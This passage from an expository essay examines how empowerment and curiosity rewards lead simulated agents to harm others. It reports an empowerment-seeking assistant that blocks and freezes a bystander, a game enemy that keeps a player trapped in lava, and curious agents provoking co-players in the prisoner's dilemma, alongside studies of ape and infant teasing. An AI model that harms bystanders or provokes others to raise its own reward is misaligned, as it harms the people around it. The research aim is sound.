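When outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent on an open floor that can stay put or move in four directions has a one-step empowerment of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. In a corner, where it can reach only three squares, it has ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If every action leads to the same result, or the result is random whatever the agent does, its empowerment is zero.

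Transfer empowerment applies the same calculation to two agents. It measures how much one agent's actions could change what another agent observes. A robot beside the sorter's door could have high transfer empowerment even if it never touched the door, whereas an influence reward would encourage it to bang the door some of the time. Jaques and colleagues observe that game characters rewarded for transfer empowerment tended simply to stay near the player.

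Transfer empowerment also doesn't require the co-player to react, because an agent that can push a helpless co-player around still controls what that co-player observes. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues gives an agent some reason to keep its co-players active, since a co-player that can't choose between actions yields no reward. A reward for control alone doesn't give the agent that reason.

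### Game characters that take control away

Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted enemies for a video game that could adapt to new levels and abilities without new instructions. In a small dungeon game, they gave the enemy a rule for choosing the action that maximises

0.5·𝔈_enemy − 0.5·𝔈_player + 0.1·𝔈_transfer

The enemy looks three steps ahead and assumes that the player will move at random. It recalculates all three quantities before each move and doesn't learn. Guckelsberger and colleagues then changed the enemy's abilities and surroundings and described how it behaved.

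On a platform surrounded by lava, an enemy that could only move approached the player and blocked its way. When the enemy could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and stopped the player from climbing out. When it could also heal the player, it kept the player alive in the lava but too weak to escape. Killing the player would have reduced the enemy's own empowerment, because the enemy could control a living player. When the enemy's own empowerment was given less weight, it let the player die.

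In another level, the enemy stood on triggers that fired distant turrets as the player walked past. Changing the weights changed how the enemy behaved. With the default weights and a ranged attack, it stayed in its own area and shot the player only if the player entered. With no weight on its own empowerment and a weight of −1 on the player's, it chased and attacked the player.

The designers programmed the enemy to reduce the player's empowerment, so its hostility was expected. The healing example is more interesting because part of the cruelty came from the term for the enemy's own empowerment, which doesn't include any instruction to harm anyone. The study describes a few selected situations and doesn't count how often each behaviour occurred. It also gives little reason to call the behaviour provocation, because the enemy gains from limiting what the player can do whether or not the player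 reacts.

### Disempowering a bystander by accident

An agent can take control away from others even if its goal is to help someone. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to increase the empowerment of one simulated person, the user, while a bystander was present. Both people were trying to reach a goal square that they could occupy at the same time, so they had no need to compete. The assistant didn't know their goals and earned reward only by giving the user more control.

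In one layout, the user started behind a box in a corner and the bystander had to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push the box away from the user and into the hallway, where it blocked the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but neither option would have earned it more reward.

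Yang and colleagues repeated this with four measures of the user's control or choice, including estimated empowerment and the number of squares the user could reach. They also tried an assistant that could push but not pull, one that could move any box without being in the room, and one that could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In the example layout for each setting, all four measures led the assistant to disempower the bystander. They made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the keys and goals, and an assistant that maximised estimated empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

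The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on. A simple calculation suggests why this could help the user. Suppose the user can either stay put or try to walk through a passage, and the bystander blocks the passage at random half the time. The user's one-step empowerment is then about 0.22 nats. If the assistant freezes the bystander outside the passage, the user's empowerment rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the user's choice now determines where the user ends up.

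Rewards for control can thus make an agent suppress a co-player's behaviour, whereas a prediction-error reward encourages it to cause behaviour that is hard to predict. The assistant isn't provoking the bystander under the definition used for the banging robot, because it gains nothing from the bystander's reaction. Freezing is closer to an attack for reward, and blocking the hallway with the box is accidental interference, though the bystander's loss is real in both cases.

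Yang and colleagues also derive a condition for when such losses are certain. Consider actions that increase the user's empowerment but reduce the bystander's by at least δ each. If the assistant takes these actions more often than a reference assistant, by a total of η, and everything else it does differently makes up for at most ε of the loss, the bystander loses at least

ηδ − ε

Disempowerment is therefore guaranteed when ηδ is greater than ε, but we can't tell from this condition how common such situations are. Yang and colleagues designed their example layouts to contain a bottleneck, and they note that disempowerment doesn't happen in every layout. The figure of 106 out of 110 applies to variations on one such design, not to homes or hospitals in general.

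They then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 variations where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that ignored the bystander. The method would also be difficult to extend to a crowd, because the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander could take.

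## What provocation costs when others remember and retaliate

So far, the sorting robot has had no way to retaliate against the first robot for banging the door. Other co-players may remember a disturbance and respond to it later, when the agent wants something from them. Game theorists often study such retaliation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but players who meet again can punish it.

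### Two co-players that look the same

Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 has cooperated with the same co-player for a long time. The co-player might be playing tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, or grim trigger, which cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. Both strategies cooperate in every round while the agent does, so the agent can't tell them apart by watching.

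Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points to the agent. Suppose it defects once to see what happens. Against tit-for-tat it gets 5 points, then nothing in the next round, when it cooperates again and the co-player retaliates. After that, both cooperate as before. The defection therefore costs

(3 + 0.9 × 3) − (5 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.7

Against grim trigger, the agent can never restore cooperation, so the best it can do afterwards is to keep defecting for 1 point a round. The cost is

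30 − (5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9)) = 30 − 14 = 16

The gap is wider for a more patient agent. An agent that defects once loses 3γ − 2 points against tit-for-tat and (3 − γ)/(1 − γ) − 5 points against grim trigger. At γ = 0.99, these losses are 0.97 and 196 points.

### A payment of one point

Suppose the agent gets a one-time curiosity reward for the defection, worth 1 task point. This exceeds the 0.7 points it loses by defecting against tit-for-tat. A more patient agent would still gain by defecting, because the loss, 3γ − 2, is below 1 for every discount factor γ below 1. The reward is far too small to justify provoking grim trigger, but the agent doesn't know which strategy it faces. If all its earlier co-players played tit-for-tat, it will defect against grim trigger too.

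The agent can't tell from the first retaliation which strategy it has provoked, since both defect in the next round. To find out, it has to cooperate in that round and see whether the co-player cooperates in the one after. If the agent cooperates in both rounds and the co-player is playing grim trigger, the agent loses 17.7 points instead of 16. A reward of 1 for the experiment then makes it worthwhile only if the agent puts the chance of grim trigger below about 1.8%.

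Knowing which strategy it faces also doesn't help the agent earn task reward, because cooperation is the best reply to both. An agent rewarded only for points would have no reason to find out, which makes the defection a clear case of provocation.

Some learning algorithms run the same risk without any curiosity reward. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, describe a deliberately optimistic learner. When it has never tried a sequence of moves, it assumes that the opponent will respond in the way that suits the learner best. In the prisoner's dilemma, it expects the opponent to keep cooperating while the learner defects. Chakraborty and Stone prove that their method eventually finds the best reply if every history of play stays reachable. Grim trigger breaks that condition because, after one defection, the learner can never return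 to a history in which the opponent has recently cooperated.

They conclude that no learner can play optimally against both grim trigger and an opponent that always cooperates unless it can start again. They propose that the learner meet many opponents from the same population, with a clean history each time. It can then lose one opponent's cooperation for good and apply what it learned to the rest. A curious agent would benefit in the same way only if its novelty counts carried over between opponents. If the counts were reset for each one, it would provoke every new opponent for the same bonus.

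A learner's score can also leave out the damage from an experiment that provokes permanent retaliation. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proposes a measure called open-ended regret, which compares the learner's average payoff with what a good strategy could guarantee after the worst possible start. Against grim trigger, the worst start includes a defection, so the benchmark is 1 point a round. A learner that triggered permanent retaliation and now gets 1 point a round has no regret by this measure, although it could have been getting 3. The measure is reasonable for judging whether a learner eventually found a good reply, but not for judging whether exploring was worth the damage.

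### Weighing the lesson against the damage

An agent can consider the damage its experiments might do when it plans them. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, built an agent that learned models of its rivals while playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It did better than both reinforcement learners and non-adaptive agents, and exploration improved its results significantly. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, let the agent choose its experiments by looking ahead. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible models of its opponent, then judges each action by how much it adds in the long run to both its payoff and its knowledge of the opponent. In their experiments, this worked better than other ways of exploring.

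A small example shows how such a calculation can favour a defection. Suppose the co-player always cooperates with probability q and otherwise plays grim trigger. If the agent defects from now on, it gets 5 points every round from the unconditional cooperator, worth 50 in total, and 14 in total from grim trigger. Defecting is better than cooperating when

50q + 14(1 − q) > 30

which means q must be above 44%. Here the knowledge is valuable, because the agent can exploit one of the possible co-players. If the choice is between tit-for-tat and grim trigger instead, the same calculation tells the agent to keep cooperating.

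Adding the curiosity reward of 1 lowers the threshold only slightly, from 44% to 42%. The reward matters much more when the agent is trying to tell whether its opponent plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the agent would otherwise have no reason to defect. Lookahead protects an agent only if the agent includes grim trigger among its models of the opponent and assigns it a realistic probability.

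### A strategy that defects and apologises

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here. Tit-for-tat won both. One entry in the second tournament, David Gladstein's TESTER, defected in the first round to test whether its opponent would retaliate. According to Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, if the opponent ever defects, TESTER responds by cooperating and then plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. If the opponent doesn't retaliate, TESTER cooperates for two rounds and then defects every other round.

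Against tit-for-tat, the test lasts two rounds. Each player gets 5 points in one round and nothing in the other, and both cooperate from the third round on. Without discounting, each finishes one point worse off than if they had cooperated throughout. With discounting, TESTER loses 0.7 points, while tit-for-tat, the player being tested, loses 1.2 because its bad round comes first.

More forgiving opponents lose much more. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, which TESTER never makes. Once TESTER starts alternating, it averages 4 points a round and tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5, half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but it came 24th in the second, where TESTER and other entries took advantage of forgiving opponents.

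TESTER came 46th out of 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat again came first overall, and TESTER rose to 36th. TESTER fell to 53rd when each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, and came 155th out of 272 in a larger tournament. Probing was therefore a mediocre strategy in all these settings, though the rankings also reflect everything else TESTER did.

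Axelrod found that a program's average score could be predicted from its scores against five strategies, including TESTER. When Knight and colleagues repeated the analysis, those five scores accounted for about 96% of the variation in average score. TESTER had the smallest effect of the five, and an extra point per round against it was associated with about 0.06 more points per round overall.

TESTER defected first to find opponents it could exploit, so that move was an attempt to earn task reward. A curious agent might make the same move, but it would have no built-in reason to apologise afterwards. Its next move would depend on whether it expected more reward from making peace or from continuing to fight.

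### When retaliation is new as well

A one-off payment assumes that only the defection is new. For an agent that has known nothing but cooperation, the retaliation is new too. Suppose the agent describes its situation by both players' last moves and gets a count-based bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to each situation. The bonus for mutual cooperation has already shrunk to almost nothing. If the agent defects against tit-for-tat and then cooperates, it visits two unfamiliar situations. In one it has just defected against a cooperator, and in the other it has just cooperated with a defector. The nth such exchange brings a bonus of

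(1 + 0.9)/√n

and still costs 0.7 task points. The bonus exceeds the cost for the first seven exchanges, so the agent provokes its co-player seven times, whereas the one-off payment was enough for only one defection.

The bonus can also make the agent delay making peace. Some co-players punish for longer than tit-for-tat but not forever. Chakraborty and Stone tested their learner against one that defects as long as it sees a defection in the last k rounds. To restore cooperation, the agent has to cooperate for k rounds while getting nothing. The table gives the task points the agent loses by defecting once in the game used here, and the further points it loses if it delays peace by one round of mutual defection.

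| Rounds of punishment | Cost of one defection | Cost of one more round of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.05 |

Longer punishment deters an agent that knows about it in advance, because the first defection loses more reward. But it can prolong the conflict with an agent that learns about it only after defecting, because making peace then requires giving up more reward. If the co-player punishes for ten rounds, even a tiny advantage in curiosity reward from fighting is enough to delay peace. If the punishment lasts eleven rounds or more, the agent does better by never making peace, even without a curiosity bonus.

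Against grim trigger, the agent keeps getting a bonus for mutual defection, but the bonus shrinks each round. From the first defection onwards, the discounted bonuses total about 5.0 points, less than a third of the 16 points the agent loses through the conflict. The bonus would have to be roughly three times as large for an agent that recognised grim trigger to provoke it.

### Two curious agents

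A conflict can last longer if both players are curious. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, except that A defects once to see what B does. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection, and they keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. After discounting, A loses 3.7 points compared with steady cooperation, and B loses 6.3.

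One more curious defection can make this much worse. If A defects again just as B is retaliating, each copies the other's defection from then on. Each then gets 1 point a round, as if both were playing grim trigger, although both strategies respond only to the previous round.

Agents that plan ahead can stop retaliating, because either one can let a defection pass and cooperate. If each agent expects a single retaliation for each of its defections, retaliating once more earns it 0.7 fewer task points than cooperating. The exchange ends once the curiosity bonus for another exchange has fallen below 0.7 for both agents. If the bonus is still above 0.7 for one of them, that agent keeps starting new exchanges. Mutual defection continues only if each agent gets about 1.7 points more curiosity reward each round than it would by making peace.

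If both agents respond in the same way each time, the exchange soon ends. With the count-based bonus from the previous example, each agent has a reason to defect about seven times. But the bonus lasts longer if the agents count longer histories. With a memory of five rounds, an agent can produce only 64 histories against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move. If the other agent also varies its moves, 1,024 histories are possible. Each agent's experiments then create new situations for the other, so the bonus takes much longer to run out.

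A prediction-error reward could keep the conflict going indefinitely if each agent's learning kept changing its responses in ways the other couldn't predict. A learning-progress reward is less likely to do so. In the earlier example of a sorter that changed its response every fifty bangs, learning progress was about 0.02 per bang, so the curiosity weight β would have to be around 35 to offset a loss of 0.7.

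Forgiveness helps to end these exchanges, but curiosity limits how much a co-player can forgive before defection becomes profitable. If a co-player ignores a fraction f of defections, a single defection lowers the agent's payoff by 0.7 − 2.7f on average. Without curiosity, the co-player can therefore ignore up to 26% of defections. If each defection also brings the agent a bonus of 0.5, the limit falls to 7%. One defection leads to three retaliations on average when both players ignore a quarter of defections, and to about thirteen when they ignore 7%. With a lasting bonus above 0.7, defection is profitable even if the co-player retaliates every time.

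In more complex environments, a conflict can spread to other players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes one in which players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls painted in their own colour. They can break through the walls and invade each other, but destroyed walls never come back, and a player hit twice is permanently out of the game. A player that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended, which gives others a reason to invade it. This permanent damage has much the same effect as grim trigger, even if every player is willing to forgive.

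### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have measured retaliation caused by a curiosity reward. The closest is probably the circle experiment by Fernando and colleagues, but neither of its two curious agents could take anything from the other, so there was nothing to retaliate for. The predictions about curious agents in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore untested calculations.

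Experiments and models of repeated games show that exploration can help cooperation, though the exploration they study doesn't come from a curiosity reward. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes a program that models its opponent and picks the move with the best payoff over the next two turns. Without exploration, the program always defected and got about 1 point a round. A period of random moves let it build a better model, which raised its average payoff and improved its place in a tournament. Too much exploration made it play almost like a random strategy.

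*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) also finds that a moderate amount of exploration best supports cooperation, in this case between two learners playing a prisoner's dilemma whose conditions change with their behaviour. With little exploration, the learners reached cooperation from only about half of the possible starting policies and otherwise stayed near defection. With a moderate amount, they reached it from any starting policy. Too much exploration undermined the cooperation that future rewards would otherwise have sustained.

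A novelty bonus could start a conflict or help to end one, depending on what the agents are used to. It encourages defection after a long period of cooperation, because defection is then new, and it could encourage cooperation after a long conflict for the same reason. This is conjecture, but it suggests that curiosity does most harm between agents that already get along.

Exploration also changes which forms of retaliation are stable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a game in which each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger one. When the recipient gained four times what the giver lost, grim trigger became unstable between patient players who explored a little, presumably because players stuck in mutual defection had a lot to gain from trying to cooperate again. Win-stay, lose-shift was stable under the same conditions. Players using it repeat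 their last move after a good result and switch after a bad one, so two of them return to cooperation soon after a single defection.

However, win-stay, lose-shift would deter provocation poorly with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent that defects against it twice in a row gets 5 points and then 1, a discounted total of 5.9, compared with 5.7 for cooperating in both rounds. The agent would therefore gain by provoking this co-player even without a curiosity reward.

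Whether learners settle on such a strategy can depend on how fast they learn. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies two agents that choose their moves using a model that also tracks their uncertainty. At some learning rates, the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift and cooperated, but at others they eventually defected permanently. A defection motivated by curiosity might therefore disrupt one pair of learners briefly but start a permanent conflict in another, even if both pairs had the same curiosity reward.

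## Provocation as a way of learning about others in apes and children

Young apes also provoke others, and researchers have watched them do it for decades. Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill (2020), in *Just kidding*, quote a 1980 description of juvenile chimpanzees that walked up to adults sitting quietly and threw sand or sticks at them. If an adult jumped up, the juvenile ran away but soon came back to throw more sand.

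A young ape that provokes an adult risks a beating and gets no food, but it may learn how the adult reacts. Researchers can't remove an ape's curiosity to test this, so the evidence comes from whom young apes provoke and what makes them continue or stop.

### Two explanations for harassment

In the 1980s, Otto Adang studied how young chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands pestered adults by stamping, throwing things, hitting and kicking. According to Boose (2017), in *Behavior and Socioendocrinology of Bonobos (Pan paniscus)*, Adang found that they mostly picked adults other than their mother and the females who helped look after them. They carried on longer if the adult fought back or submitted, and generally stopped if it ignored them or was friendly.

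Adang's exploratory-aggression hypothesis is that harassment reduces a young ape's uncertainty about how others will respond. An attack and a submissive gesture both show where the two apes stand in the hierarchy, so the youngster can better predict or control the adult's behaviour next time. An adult that does nothing reveals much less. Adang also thought that young chimpanzees were investigating authority, because they harassed males and females differently. They mostly used milder threats, such as mock charges, on the males, who outrank the females, and were more likely to hit or kick the females.

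Nishida (2003) proposed the rank-improvement hypothesis after watching wild chimpanzees in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains. Almost all the harassers were young males, and most of their targets were adult females, whom a male has to outrank before he can compete with other males. The harassers went on for longer when the target reacted.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they predict when an adult submits. If a young ape is exploring, an adult that submits should interest it about as much as one that fights back. If the young ape is trying to climb the hierarchy, it should lose interest once the adult submits, because it has achieved its goal.

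### The test in bonobos

Boose and White (2017), in *Harassment of adults by immatures in bonobos (Pan paniscus)*, tested both hypotheses in a species where females can hold the highest ranks. They watched eight adults and eight younger bonobos, from infants to adolescents, at the Columbus Zoo in Ohio for 909 hours over two summers. They counted each time a youngster aggressively pestered an adult for no apparent reason, excluding cases with a play face (the relaxed, open-mouthed expression of apes at play) or within two minutes of a conflict. For each of the 413 cases, they noted the adult's first response and whether the youngster continued.

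| Question | Exploratory aggression | Rank improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which responses prolong harassment? | Aggression and submission | Aggression more than submission | Aggression and submission |
| Whom do youngsters harass? | All adults, but their own mother less | Mostly low-ranking adults they don't yet outrank | Mostly low-ranking adults, never their own mother or the top female |
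| Does the form depend on the adult's rank? | Yes, with more physical contact for low ranks | No prediction | Yes, as predicted |
| Who draws the most aggression or submission? | No prediction | Adolescents, as the greater threat to an adult's rank | Adolescents |

The first result favours exploration, but the last suggests that adults saw the older youngsters as rivals. The two oldest adolescents kept harassing adults who had already submitted to them in other disputes. This may not count against the rank hypothesis, because those adults could still make the adolescents submit, so their relative rank may not have been settled. Boose and White concluded that harassment serves both exploration and competition for rank.

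In this group, adult males received more harassment than adult females, the reverse of the pattern in chimpanzees. Males held the lowest ranks here, so a target's rank probably matters more than its sex.

The statistical tests treated the 413 cases as independent, although they came from only eight youngsters. Adolescents drew the strongest reactions, but they may also have been more persistent in general, so the reactions didn't necessarily cause the persistence. Boose and White also didn't test whether the youngsters became better at predicting adults, or whether they left an adult alone once its reactions were familiar. A young bonobo might keep provoking an adult because the reactions are exciting, even if it learns nothing from them.

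### Teasing in four species of ape

Adang, like Boose and White, excluded playful provocation. In *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species*, Laumer, Winkler and colleagues (2024) looked for it in 75 hours of video of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The videos followed one juvenile, aged three to five, in each of four zoo groups.

Laumer and colleagues began with 504 spontaneous interactions that seemed playful, harassing or provocative. They removed those with an immediate practical benefit, such as getting food, as well as rough-and-tumble play and several other categories, which left 284. They looked for five signs of teasing in these: one-sided action, surprise at the start, looking to the target for a response, provocative behaviour such as waving something in front of the target, and persistence. The final set had 142 events. Of these, 129 showed at least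 three of the signs. The other 13 showed only two, but all three coders judged them to be teasing.

In *Does playful teasing help great apes learn about social relationships?*, Winkler and Cartmill describe a typical case. Azibo, a juvenile chimpanzee, poked an adult named Bambari in the back while she was grooming another female. She ignored him, so he poked her several more times and pushed her with both hands. She shooed him away and went back to grooming. He prodded her again, climbed onto her back and rolled over her head, until she gently pushed him off.

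Other teasers were similarly persistent when the target ignored them or barely reacted. They repeated an action in 84% of events, switched to another action or made the same one faster or bigger in 62%, and looked at the target's face in 87%. These figures are probably too high for teasing in general, because looking and persistence were among the signs used to select the events. An ape that poked another once and gave up was less likely to be included.

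The persistence seems to conflict with the bonobo study, in which harassment was less likely to continue after a neutral response, but both results may be right. Laumer and colleagues studied a milder kind of behaviour and didn't compare how often teasers continued after different responses.

Targets rarely became aggressive. Their first response was to ignore the teaser in 41% of events, to play or be friendly in 26%, to show mild annoyance in 24% and to move away in 5%. They attacked or threatened at once in 4% of events, and at some point in 5%. Laumer and colleagues left out encounters that looked purely aggressive, so these rates apply to teasing and not to every kind of provocation.

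### What infants do when someone gets upset

Human infants begin to tease around eight or nine months. One form is provocative non-compliance, in which the infant plays with a rule it knows. *Playful teasing and the emergence of pretence* (Reddy, Williams and Costall, 2022) describes an 11-month-old girl who had learned not to touch hot things. When her mother warned her that a cup was hot, she flicked a finger at it while watching her mother's face. The paper also describes a 13-month-old boy who, when his mother told him not to scream, opened his mouth and screamed silently.

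Reddy and colleagues relied on parents they had trained to report an infant's gaze and expression, and what happened before and after. They also checked that the infant could obey the rule at other times. This helped them separate infants who wanted the cup from infants who wanted to see what their mother would do. Reddy and Mireault suggest in *Teasing and Clowning in Infancy* that such teasing can test the limits of another person's reactions or tolerance.

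Eckert and colleagues note in their review that infants rarely repeated acts that had distressed someone. But in *Infant Clowns*, Reddy found from interviews with parents that most infants between 7 and 11 months deliberately repeated actions that had made others laugh. Infants therefore seem to care what kind of reaction they get, since an infant that only wanted to cause surprising reactions would have no particular reason to avoid causing distress.

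This restraint may depend on whom infants are teasing. Most of the reports involve parents, and Reddy and colleagues point out that the parents' indulgence and amusement helped make the teasing positive. When infants persisted despite a negative reaction, the target was usually a brother or sister. They snatched a sibling's dummy or favourite toy, or changed the television channel.

Infants also use force on people who have done nothing to them. In two studies of infants aged 11 to 24 months, one using mothers' reports and the other direct observation, Dahl found that more than half of the infants' acts of force against people were unprovoked and came without signs of distress. The infants may have been exploring what happens when they hit someone, or trying to pet someone and using too much force. Unprovoked force declined late in the second year, which would fit either explanation.

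### Testing a bond

Adang's hypothesis is mainly about dominance, whereas Winkler and Cartmill argue that playful teasing teaches an ape how much a particular partner values their relationship. They build on a 1977 idea from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, in which one animal imposes a small burden on another and watches the response. The more the partner values the relationship, the more reason it has to put up with the annoyance rather than damage the bond. Tolerance is informative because it is a burden on the partner and therefore hard to fake.

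For example, suppose one adult will put up with three units of annoyance from a juvenile and another will put up with eight. A single poke causes one unit, and both adults ignore it, so the juvenile can't tell them apart. If the juvenile keeps poking until it has caused five units, the first adult pushes it away and the second still does nothing. This would explain why teasers repeat and escalate their actions, and why they watch the target's face, since they need to stop before the target loses its temper.

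An adult's tolerance of teasing depends on more than its bond with the juvenile. The adult may be in a good mood, or may ignore a small juvenile because its pokes don't hurt. To learn about the bond itself, the juvenile would have to allow for these other causes, perhaps by teasing the same adult on several occasions.

Some monkeys appear to test each other in riskier ways. Pairs of wild white-faced capuchins put their fingers in each other's eyes and noses, and Perry and Smolla found that the pattern of these rituals across pairs fitted bond-testing better than the other explanations they considered. Male baboons greet each other by handling each other's genitals, and in olive baboons these greetings succeed most often between males with close bonds. In Guinea baboons, low-ranking males received more of the intense greetings. This fits bond-testing less well, because researchers had suggested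 that low-ranking males have the greatest need to test others, in which case they should have initiated more of these greetings.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Winkler and Cartmill list five other explanations for teasing and what each predicts. The table compares some of these predictions with what Laumer and colleagues observed.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
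| Enjoyment | Teasing resembles play and leads to play | Play or friendliness was the first response in 26% of events |
| Learning social norms | Juveniles tease most | Juveniles started 96 of 134 events between a juvenile and an adult |
| Improving rank | Teasers aim at those just above them | A young male chimpanzee teased adult males more than females |
| Enforcing rank | Teasers aim at those below them | Adults started the other 38 events, but used gentler actions than juveniles |
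| Venting aggression | Teasing follows conflict or frustration | The teaser was relaxed beforehand in 61% of events |
| Testing a bond | Teasers aim at uncertain relationships | Not measured |

The observations count most clearly against the idea that teasing vents aggression. Simple enjoyment also looks like an incomplete explanation, because teasers seldom used the gestures with which apes normally invite play, and they usually carried on without getting any. The evidence on rank is mixed. The young chimpanzee's choice of targets doesn't fit Nishida's hypothesis, but the young bonobo mostly teased the lowest-ranking female, which could fit either rank explanation. The observations covered only one or two juveniles per species, so these patterns could easily be individual habits.

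Young apes also tended to leave their mothers alone. The juvenile bonobo and orangutan never teased theirs, and the two juvenile chimpanzees directed only 14% and 8% of their teasing at theirs. This is a problem for the enjoyment explanation, because young apes often play with their mothers. It fits bond-testing, since a mother's commitment is rarely in doubt, but it fits Adang's hypothesis equally well because a young ape already knows how its mother behaves. (The young gorilla aimed 71% of his teasing at his mother, though his group had only four members.)

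A teaser would watch the target's face whether it was testing a bond or learning social norms, so this behavior doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. A better test would measure each relationship first, for instance by the share of a pair's interactions that are friendly, as Perry and Smolla did with capuchins. If apes are testing bonds, teasing should be most common in relationships of middling quality. An ape that only wants to know how many pokes adults generally allow could learn this from any adult and then stop.

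Knowing what teasers do afterwards would also help. If they have learned something about a bond, they might later turn for support to the adults who tolerated them. Even this could be hard to detect because, as Winkler and Cartmill point out, a test that goes well may leave the relationship unchanged.

### How tolerance keeps teasing cheap

A young ape can test others at little risk because most of them punish it lightly or not at all. If a target punished the first poke forever, as grim trigger does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the harm to the young ape would far outweigh what it learned. Even among the Columbus bonobos, where adults responded with aggression or submission more often than not, only 14 of the 413 cases of harassment escalated into a conflict.

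Teasers also help keep the risk down. Laumer and colleagues saw them use a play face or another play signal in 37% of events, though seldom at the start, and this may have shown the target that the teasing wasn't serious. In Columbus, the young bonobos mostly kept to mild threats with high-ranking adults and never harassed the top female. In other situations, she often wounded group members that provoked her, including young ones. The low rate of retaliation is therefore partly due to the youngsters' choice of targets, and a bonobo that picked targets at random would presumably get hurt more often.

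Harassment that has little downside for a youngster can still harm the adult. For five of the eight adults in Columbus, harassment by youngsters made up more than half of the aggression they received. Boose reports that these five often fled, screamed or grimaced in fear, and that captivity limited their room to get away.

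## Disruption reported in multi-agent training and in language models

Boose and White counted how often young bonobos harassed adults and recorded how the adults responded, but researchers who give curiosity rewards to several learning agents usually report only the agents' task scores. A low score could mean that the agents provoked each other, that curiosity distracted them from the task, or that it made training unstable, so that their policies changed erratically instead of improving. *PIMAEX* notes that exploration by several agents has received much less study than exploration by one, so there are also few experiments to examine.

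### Three curiosity rewards in four small games

In *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2019) tested a count-based bonus, a prediction-error reward and RND in four games on a flat surface. In the communication game, one agent tells another which of three landmarks to go to. In the navigation game, three agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In the deception game, two agents try to reach a landmark without revealing to an adversary which one it is. In the predator–prey game, three chasers try to catch a faster agent.

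Schäfer trained the agents with two algorithms, independent Q-learning and MADDPG. Independent Q-learning trains each agent as if the others were part of the environment. MADDPG gives each agent a second network, a critic, which estimates future reward during training from all the agents' observations and actions.

In the original games, where task reward is frequent, curiosity didn't help. It slightly lowered the scores of the MADDPG agents in the communication, navigation and deception games, and made almost no difference to the independent learners. Schäfer suggests that MADDPG is more sensitive to changes in reward because its networks depend on each other during training. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each condition had only three random seeds and Schäfer calls the disturbance slight in one place and considerable in another.

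In the predator–prey game, the MADDPG agents' scores became steadier with the prediction-error and RND rewards, but this was because the prey escaped more often, apparently since the curious chasers never learned to chase properly. The chasers' curiosity did affect the prey, but by leaving it less disturbed. Distraction explains this better than provocation, because a chaser steadily rewarded for making its prey run would have had to stay close to it. The prey was also curious, which may have made it harder to catch.

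The weight on curiosity was high enough to make provocation worthwhile in principle. Schäfer set β to 5, and the count-based bonus for a new observation is 1, so seeing something for the first time was worth 5 task points. The penalty for a collision in the navigation game was 1 point. An agent could therefore gain by bumping into a partner if this led to an observation it had seen fewer than 25 times and its alternatives offered nothing new. The published scores combine collisions with distances from the landmarks, so we can't tell from them whether curious agents collided more.

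Curiosity was much more useful when Schäfer gave out task reward only once per episode. MADDPG agents without curiosity stood still or wandered about, while those with it learned the intended behaviour in most of the games, although they still scored lower than agents with frequent task reward. The count-based bonus worked best, probably because it faded quickly and stopped interfering. An agent also gives up the least task reward by provoking others when that reward is rare, so designers have most reason to add curiosity in the settings where it is most likely to cause provocation.

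### Whose surprise counts

*Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues, 2022) examines why a reward that works for one agent can fail for a team. The agents earned task reward only when all were at their landmarks at once. In one version of the task, they all had to reach the same distant landmark, and in the other they had to split up between two landmarks on opposite sides of the map.

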